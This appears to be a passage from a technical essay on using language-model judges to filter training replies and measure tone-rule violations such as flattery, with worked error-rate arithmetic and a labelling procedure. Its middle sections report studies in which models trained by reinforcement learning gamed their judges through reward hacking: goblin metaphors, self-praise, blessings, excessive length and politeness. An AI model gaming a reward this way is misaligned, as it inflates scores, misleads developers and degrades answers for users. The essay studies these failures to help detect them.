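Developers also use judges to choose which replies a model is trained on. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, 200 of them flattering, and the same judge (60% detection, 5% false alarms) filters them. It rejects 120 flattering replies and 40 good ones. Of the 840 it accepts, 80 still teach the model to flatter, so filtering reduces the flattering share from 20% to 9.5%.

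Running the filter again would accept almost exactly the same 840 replies, because judges nearly always repeat their verdicts when their randomness is set to zero. A different judge with the same error rates would cut the share of accepted replies that should have been rejected from 9.5% to 4.2%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. Real judges make some of the same mistakes. For example, 14 judges all missed the same quarter of invalid comments on students' programs. The true figure would therefore probably be between 4.2% and 9.5%.

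The 40 good replies are probably among the warmest of the compliant ones, since the warmest replies look most like flattery. Removing them would unintentionally make the model a little colder.

Filtering can also cause the fall in the detection rate described above. If half of the 200 flattering replies are obvious and half are subtle, and the judge catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, it catches 60% overall. The filter then lets through 10 obvious replies and 70 subtle ones. If the next model flatters in those proportions, the same judge will catch only $(10\times0.9+70\times0.3)/80$, or 37.5%, of its violations, because most of them will be the subtle kind that the judge usually misses.

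### Training against a judge

A filter only lets through violations that a model happens to write, but reinforcement learning can make the model write more of them. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a judge or reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge overrates some habit, the model will write more and more of it. Researchers call this reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that its most common form is exploiting writing style, especially length.

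The clearest public case comes from training a model's character. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had trained them for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward for this personality tended to score replies with creature words higher than other replies to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

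The habit then spread to samples without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion as in samples with them. OpenAI believes that later training on the models' own replies reinforced the tic. No failing evaluation revealed it. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in a check of verbal tics, and a word count showed that "goblin" had become 175% more common after the launch of GPT-5.1. The post doesn't explain whether the reward came from a prompted judge or a reward model, but either can miss such a habit when it scores replies one at a time, because a single mention of a goblin can be charming.

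Smaller experiments have produced faults closer to flattery. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a small Qwen judge became excessively polite, kept affirming what the other person had said, and wrote implausibly long turns. Adding a reward based on length led to other tricks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model learning creative writing was producing "circular pseudo-profound dialogue" by the tenth training step and stories well over 2,000 words long by the twenty-fifth. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the repetition score for phrases in stories rose from 11.5 to 13.6 with an ordinary rubric as the reward, but fell to 7.5 with a training scheme that compared replies in pairs.

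Because a judge has many biases at once, it is hard to tell from these observations which bias caused which problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by adding a known bias to the reward. A second judge gave a bonus to any reply with a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on general instructions and on health questions, with one bias per run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. In the other two (blessings in general instructions, format in health questions), the model never learned to exploit the bias, perhaps because the feature was too rare there for the model to find it.

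The harm was sometimes large. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bias. It scored 43.2 after training with the bias towards blessings, and 36.1 with the bias towards self-praise, which was lower than before training. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by another language model, the model with the blessing habit did as well as the unbiased one (10.7 against 10.6), so a developer who relied on that benchmark wouldn't have noticed the harm.

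Models learned to exploit a judge's bias sooner when the favoured feature tended to occur in good replies. On general instructions, the bias towards certain words took hold at about step 116, while the bias towards self-praise, which was associated with worse replies, took hold at about step 478. Six runs are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, models would easily learn to exploit a bias towards compliments, because kind words and useful feedback often occur together.

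#### A better judge helps, up to a point

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's replies to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until around step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2% and began to decline, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. For science, Claude's score fell by over 21 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge can't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions, though Claude's errors could also have changed as the replies did.

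Yang and colleagues partly blame vague criteria that recur in many rubrics, such as "well-organized" and "uses clear language". Developers write the same kind of soft rule for a chatbot's character. A model can satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains. Leaving out a random third to half of the criteria at each training step made such shortcuts less rewarding. In science, the two models trained this way finished near 53% instead of 46%, but they too had dropped 16 to 18 points from their best.

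*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a weak training judge with a strong one. At each checkpoint, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share that the panel unanimously rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. This is direct evidence that error rates measured at the start of training don't hold at the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

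Even the better judge couldn't correct for what the rubric left out. The panel preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged quality without them. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate and far less concise, losing 2.9 points for conciseness on a scale from 1 to 7. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a reply should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. "Be warm" is a rule of the first kind and "don't flatter" is one of the second, so a character rubric that lists pleasant traits without limiting them gives the model an incentive to overdo them.

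Both studies use models to provide the more reliable verdict, and they cover medicine and science rather than tone. The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, which is somewhat reassuring. Reward models may be even easier to exploit than prompted judges. In the test by Wen and colleagues, the best reward model reached a tau of only 0.13 when ranking replies by how well they followed instructions, compared with 0.51 for Gemini 3 Flash.

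### An evaluation procedure

A developer who wants to know whether a new version breaks the tone rules less often can reduce these problems by taking the following steps in order.

1. **Check countable rules with code.** A program that counts words makes the same decision whichever model wrote them, so its errors can't drift. It also keeps the judge's taste for length out of the reward. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote replies 30% longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards. Simple word counts are worth running even where no rule mentions the words, since they are how OpenAI confirmed its goblins.

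2. **Ask about one narrow rule at a time.** "Be warm but not flattering" is really two rules, and a judge may pass a reply that keeps only one. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and in 33% of them the judge had accepted one half of a two-part requirement. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, have their judge check each criterion separately. The judge should also quote the words that support its verdict. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), judges gave high scores to replies that merely claimed to be correct, so the researchers regraded them with a prompt that required supporting text.

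3. **Have people label replies from the model under test, with extra borderline cases.** Deliberate violations are too easy, and a random sample contains few of the doubtful replies on which judges go wrong. The extra cases need a correction, though, or the judge will look worse than it is. If borderline replies are 10% of the total and half of the labelled sample, each ordinary reply should count nine times as much as each borderline one when the developer works out the error rates. At least two people should read each reply, to show whether there is a shared standard to measure against.

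4. **Use judges from different developers, and don't score a model only with the judge that trained it.** The tricks that worked on the Qwen judge in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of judge should rest on the labelled sample and not on a published ranking. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges on two sets of paired replies, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one and twentieth on the other. The sample should also include some replies on which the judges all agree.

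5. **Report both error rates, with the counts behind them, for each rule and each model.** "Caught 24 of 40 violations and flagged 8 of 160 compliant replies" tells a reader far more than "88% accurate", which describes the same judge. Fiedler also recommends reporting how much the judge's quality differs between the models compared, and making a weaker claim if it differs a lot.

6. **Include the uncertainty from the labelled sample in the final score.** From 24 out of 40, the true detection rate could be anything from about 45% to 74%, and from 8 out of 160, the false alarm rate could be from about 3% to 10%. Judging a million more replies doesn't narrow either range. One way to carry them through is the bootstrap, which redraws both the labelled and the unlabelled replies at random many times, recalculates the score each time and reports the spread.

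Steps 3, 5 and 6 have to be repeated for every new version, and that is the expensive part.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose the true violation rate is 10%, the judge has the usual error rates of 0.60 and 0.05, and it has read 10,000 replies. The developer wants the corrected rate to be within 3 points either way, with 95% confidence. If people label a random sample of $M$ replies, the variance formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues use becomes

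$$\frac{1}{(d-f)^2}\left(\frac{m(1-m)}{10{,}000}+\frac{p\,d(1-d)+(1-p)\,f(1-f)}{M}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the judge's sample and is tiny. The second comes from not knowing $d$ and $f$ exactly. A margin of 3 points requires a variance of $(0.03/1.96)^2$, and solving for $M$ gives about 1,090 labels.

To estimate a rate of 10% within 3 points from human labels alone, the developer needs $0.10\times0.90/(0.03/1.96)^2$, or about 384 labels. With a judge this weak, the correction formula requires nearly three times as many. The formula's advantage is that one labelled set can serve many models, but that advantage is lost when the judge's error rates change from model to model.

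So a sceptic could fairly ask what the judge is for. If people have to label several hundred replies from each new version anyway, they could count the violations themselves. The best reply is a family of methods called prediction-powered inference, which treat the human labels as the main evidence and use the judge to sharpen them. In the version that Fiedler recommends, the estimate is

$$\hat p=y+\lambda\,(m_{\text{all}}-m_{\text{lab}})$$

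where $y$ is the share of violations that people found in the labelled sample, $m_{\text{lab}}$ is the share of that sample the judge flags, and $m_{\text{all}}$ is the share it flags among all the other replies.

For example, people label 275 replies and find 30 violations, or 10.9%. The judge flags 12.0% of those 275 but only 10.5% of the 10,000. The labelled sample therefore probably has a higher rate of violations than the 10,000, and the estimate should come down a little. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much. Its best value depends on how well the judge agrees with people, and here it is about 0.53, which gives $10.9+0.53\times(10.5-12.0)$, or 10.1%. If the judge is useless, the best weight is close to zero and the human count is almost unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the simpler version, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, gives the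 right answer on average whatever the judge's error rates are, provided that the labelled replies are a fair sample.

When the judge labels many replies and its labels are given the best weight, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the Matthews correlation between the judge's labels and people's. This judge's correlation is 0.54, so it saves a little under 30%, and about 275 human labels are enough where 384 would be needed without it. A correlation of 0.7 would save about half, and 0.9 about 80%. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched 68% of about 55,000 human choices between chatbots' replies. If those choices were evenly split between two options, the saving would be only about 13%. To try to save more, that study uses the judge's labels only on comparisons where a classifier predicts that the judge will agree with people.

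The method is not always accurate. In Fiedler's maths comparison, it estimated Gemma's lead at −0.9 points, close to the true +0.3. In biology, where the judge missed nearly all of one model's mistakes, it identified the right leader but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Most versions also assume that earlier results didn't influence which replies were labelled, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer ones relax this assumption.

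A large company can afford a few hundred labels per version and per rule, but a small team with thirty rules would struggle to. Such a team could choose to label only the rules it cares about most. It should also expect to detect only big changes, because the difference between two estimates that are each accurate to within 3 points is accurate only to within about 4. It could clearly detect a fall in flattery from 10% to 2%, but not one from 10% to 8%. These methods improve only the overall estimate, so they don't help a training filter, which needs the right verdict on each reply.
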